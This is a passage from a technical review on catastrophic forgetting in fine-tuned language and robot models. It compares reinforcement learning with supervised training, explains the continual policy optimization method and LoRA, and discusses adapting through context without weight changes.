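Reinforcement learning caused forgetting, but less than supervised training did. Another common method, GRPO, lost 14 points on average. Its accuracy on the shortest-path task ended at 15 per cent, below the model's 21 per cent before any training. General abilities also declined, with the average score on eleven outside tests falling from 59.5 to 44.9 after supervised training and to 50.9 after GSPO.

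Luo and colleagues trained the supervised models on final answers alone, so those models learned to answer immediately, whereas the reinforcement learning models reasoned step by step first. The difference between 28 and 18 points therefore reflects both the training method and the answering style.

### Why a model's own answers may do less damage

Several earlier papers argue that models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found this with two families of language models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data, here the model's own answers.

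Suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. A is wrong and has a probability of 0.9, while B and C are right and have probabilities of 0.099 and 0.001. Supervised training on demonstrations that use C pushes C towards 1 and lowers both A and B. Reinforcement learning samples B about a hundred times as often as C, so it mostly raises B. If A's probability falls to 0 and B and C keep their ratio, B ends at 0.99 and C at 0.01. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then 2.3, compared with 6.9 for the supervised model. Both models now answer correctly, but supervised training has changed the policy much more.

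Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, separated the effect of the training data from that of the update rule by using supervised learning on answers generated by a model trained with reinforcement learning. This matched reinforcement learning's performance on the new task and greatly reduced forgetting, so the source of the data seems to matter more than the update rule.

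*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of forgetting in a simple linear model. Demonstrations teach a preferred style, like the preference for C over B, as well as the right answer. Fitting that style can change decisions on earlier tasks even if every demonstration is correct.

On-policy training is no guarantee, however, since the NetHack network lost most of its pretrained score under a version of PPO.

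### Luo and colleagues' objection and remedy

The example with three answers measures how far the policy moves on the new task's questions. Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far it moves on the old ones. They prove the bound

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B √(H · KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward and H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, the pieces of text a model produces. KL is the average divergence per token between the policy after the old task and the present policy, measured on the old task's questions. The KL penalty in standard GRPO uses the new task's questions and therefore leaves behaviour on the old ones free to drift. Kickstarting had the same weakness in NetHack. Adding the penalty to GRPO raised final accuracy for the 4-billion-weight model and lowered it for the 2-billion one.

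The bound identifies what to control but gives little information about the size of the loss. With B = 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, it exceeds 1 once the divergence per token passes 0.001, and it then allows any possible loss.

Their remedy, continual policy optimization (CPO), needs no stored data. It builds on EWC but replaces the Fisher information, which takes extra computation, with a simpler indicator:

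1. After each task, CPO measures how far every weight moved during training.
2. In each block of weights, it marks those that moved most, 2.5 per cent for the two larger models and 10 per cent for the smallest.
3. During later tasks, it penalises changes to all the weights it has marked so far.

CPO's penalty is proportional to the size of the change in a weight, not to its square as in EWC. Suppose a new task pulls on a weight with a force of 0.5. A penalty of |change| pushes back with a constant force of 1, so the weight stays where it is. A penalty of ½ (change)² pushes back with a force equal to the change, so the weight moves by 0.5. Such small changes add up over many weights. For the 4-billion-weight model, final average accuracy was 67.3 per cent with CPO, 57.4 with squared penalties and 55.9 with plain GSPO. Protecting randomly chosen weights gave 56.2, so the choice of weights mattered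 too.

CPO cut the average loss on earlier tasks to 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2 points for the 8-billion one. For the smallest model, the loss fell only from about 18 to 14 points.

### Where the experiments differ

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) connect the two findings in *Simple Recipe Works* by training robot models on LIBERO with reinforcement learning. Their main model had 7 billion weights and was trained without demonstrations or replay, receiving a reward only for completing a task. Its average forgetting on three suites ranged from −2.4 to 1.0 percentage points, and forgetting stayed low in a sequence of 30 tasks. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026), which also applies reinforcement learning to robot models, reports a 22 per cent gain in average success over supervised training on LIBERO.

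Hu and colleagues updated the model through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each large weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 32, LoRA's correction has 262,144 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in full training. This reduction does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. At a rank of 512, the model still forgot almost nothing, although its changes were on average about as complex as those of full training. Full training concentrated very complex changes in a few layers, which may have overwritten old skills.

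Removing any one part of the recipe damaged the model. The table lists these results with those of the other studies. The tasks and formulas differ between studies, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Study | Training | Trainable weights | Replay | Loss on earlier tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Kim and colleagues, Pi0, groceries | Imitation | Mostly LoRA | None | 70 |
| The same | Imitation | Mostly LoRA | 1,000 steps per task | −1 |
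| Zhu and colleagues, one arm | Imitation | All | None | 81 |
| Hu and colleagues, bowl suite | Supervised | LoRA | None | 79 |
| The same | Reinforcement learning | All | None | 41 |
| The same | Reinforcement learning | LoRA | None | 0.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, 4 billion weights | Supervised | All | None | 28 |
| The same | Reinforcement learning (GSPO) | All | None | 18 |

This comparison resolves much of the disagreement. The robot models that learned by imitation kept their skills only with replay, which Luo and colleagues did not use. Models forgot less with reinforcement learning than with supervised training in both studies that compared the two directly. Luo and colleagues trained all the weights, and Hu and colleagues' robot model also forgot when all its weights were trained. Luo and colleagues did not try LoRA, so it is unknown whether it would have protected their models.

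Task similarity probably matters too. The robot model forgot 1 point on the grocery suite, while Luo and colleagues' GSPO model forgot 18. The amount learned does not seem to explain the difference, since the robot model's success rose by 38 points over the whole sequence and the GSPO model gained 36 points on average by the end of training on each task. The robot's tasks were more alike. Putting butter in a basket takes nearly the same movements as putting ketchup in it, whereas reading medical images has little in common with finding a path through a grid. Luo and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for using datasets released years before the model, or a single jigsaw task, which may have made old abilities easier to keep.

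The length of training affects every comparison. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that pursuing the last gains on a new task can cause severe forgetting, and that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less than earlier work reported if developers also select models for retention. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-weight model's internal structure but learned the new task more slowly. If two runs stop after the same number of steps, the slower learner may forget less partly because it has changed less.

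The usual measure of forgetting can also miss lost ability. When Hu and colleagues replaced the large model with a 12-million-weight policy, average success fell from about 67 to 13 per cent, but the forgetting score was only 11 points. The score measures only what a model loses after training on a task, and this policy had already lost most of its pretrained ability before it reached the later tasks.

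### Adapting without changing the weights

A model can also adapt without changing its weights, by using the instruction, examples, or record of its recent actions and their results in its input. This works if pretraining covered many varied sequences in which the early part helped to predict the rest. For example, if the record shows that the yellow key did not open the door, the model may try the blue one next.

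As in the small robot policies that infer a context, everything in the weights survives, including skills that the present situation doesn't need.

However, the record can be out of date. If it contains 50 bridge crossings of 20 minutes followed by two of 45, a model that weighs them all equally predicts that the next crossing will take about 21 minutes. To react to a sudden change, the model must have learned in pretraining that recent evidence can outweigh older evidence.

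Reading a record also cannot add a skill that the weights do not support. It can help a model choose or combine behaviours, but if pretraining never produced a usable three-legged gait, a description of one is unlikely to supply the fast motor control that gait needs. The record is also limited in length. At ten decisions per second, a 3,000-step record covers five minutes, after which the evidence of the change is lost unless the agent saves it elsewhere.

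Current robot models may receive too little information to detect a sudden change. Zhu and colleagues gave π0.5 four images per decision, one from each camera, and Hu and colleagues describe the input as a single image and an instruction. Neither input includes the results of recent actions. If the gripper suddenly lost half its strength, the image before the next grasp would look much the same, and nothing in the input would indicate that the model should grip harder.

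Researchers have tested small policies with fixed weights on abrupt changes in dynamics. Li and colleagues, for example, restricted a leg of the walking Go2 robot. None of the studies of large robot models above did this. Hu and colleagues came closest, but they changed the camera, lighting or robot base position between tasks, and they trained the model to adapt.
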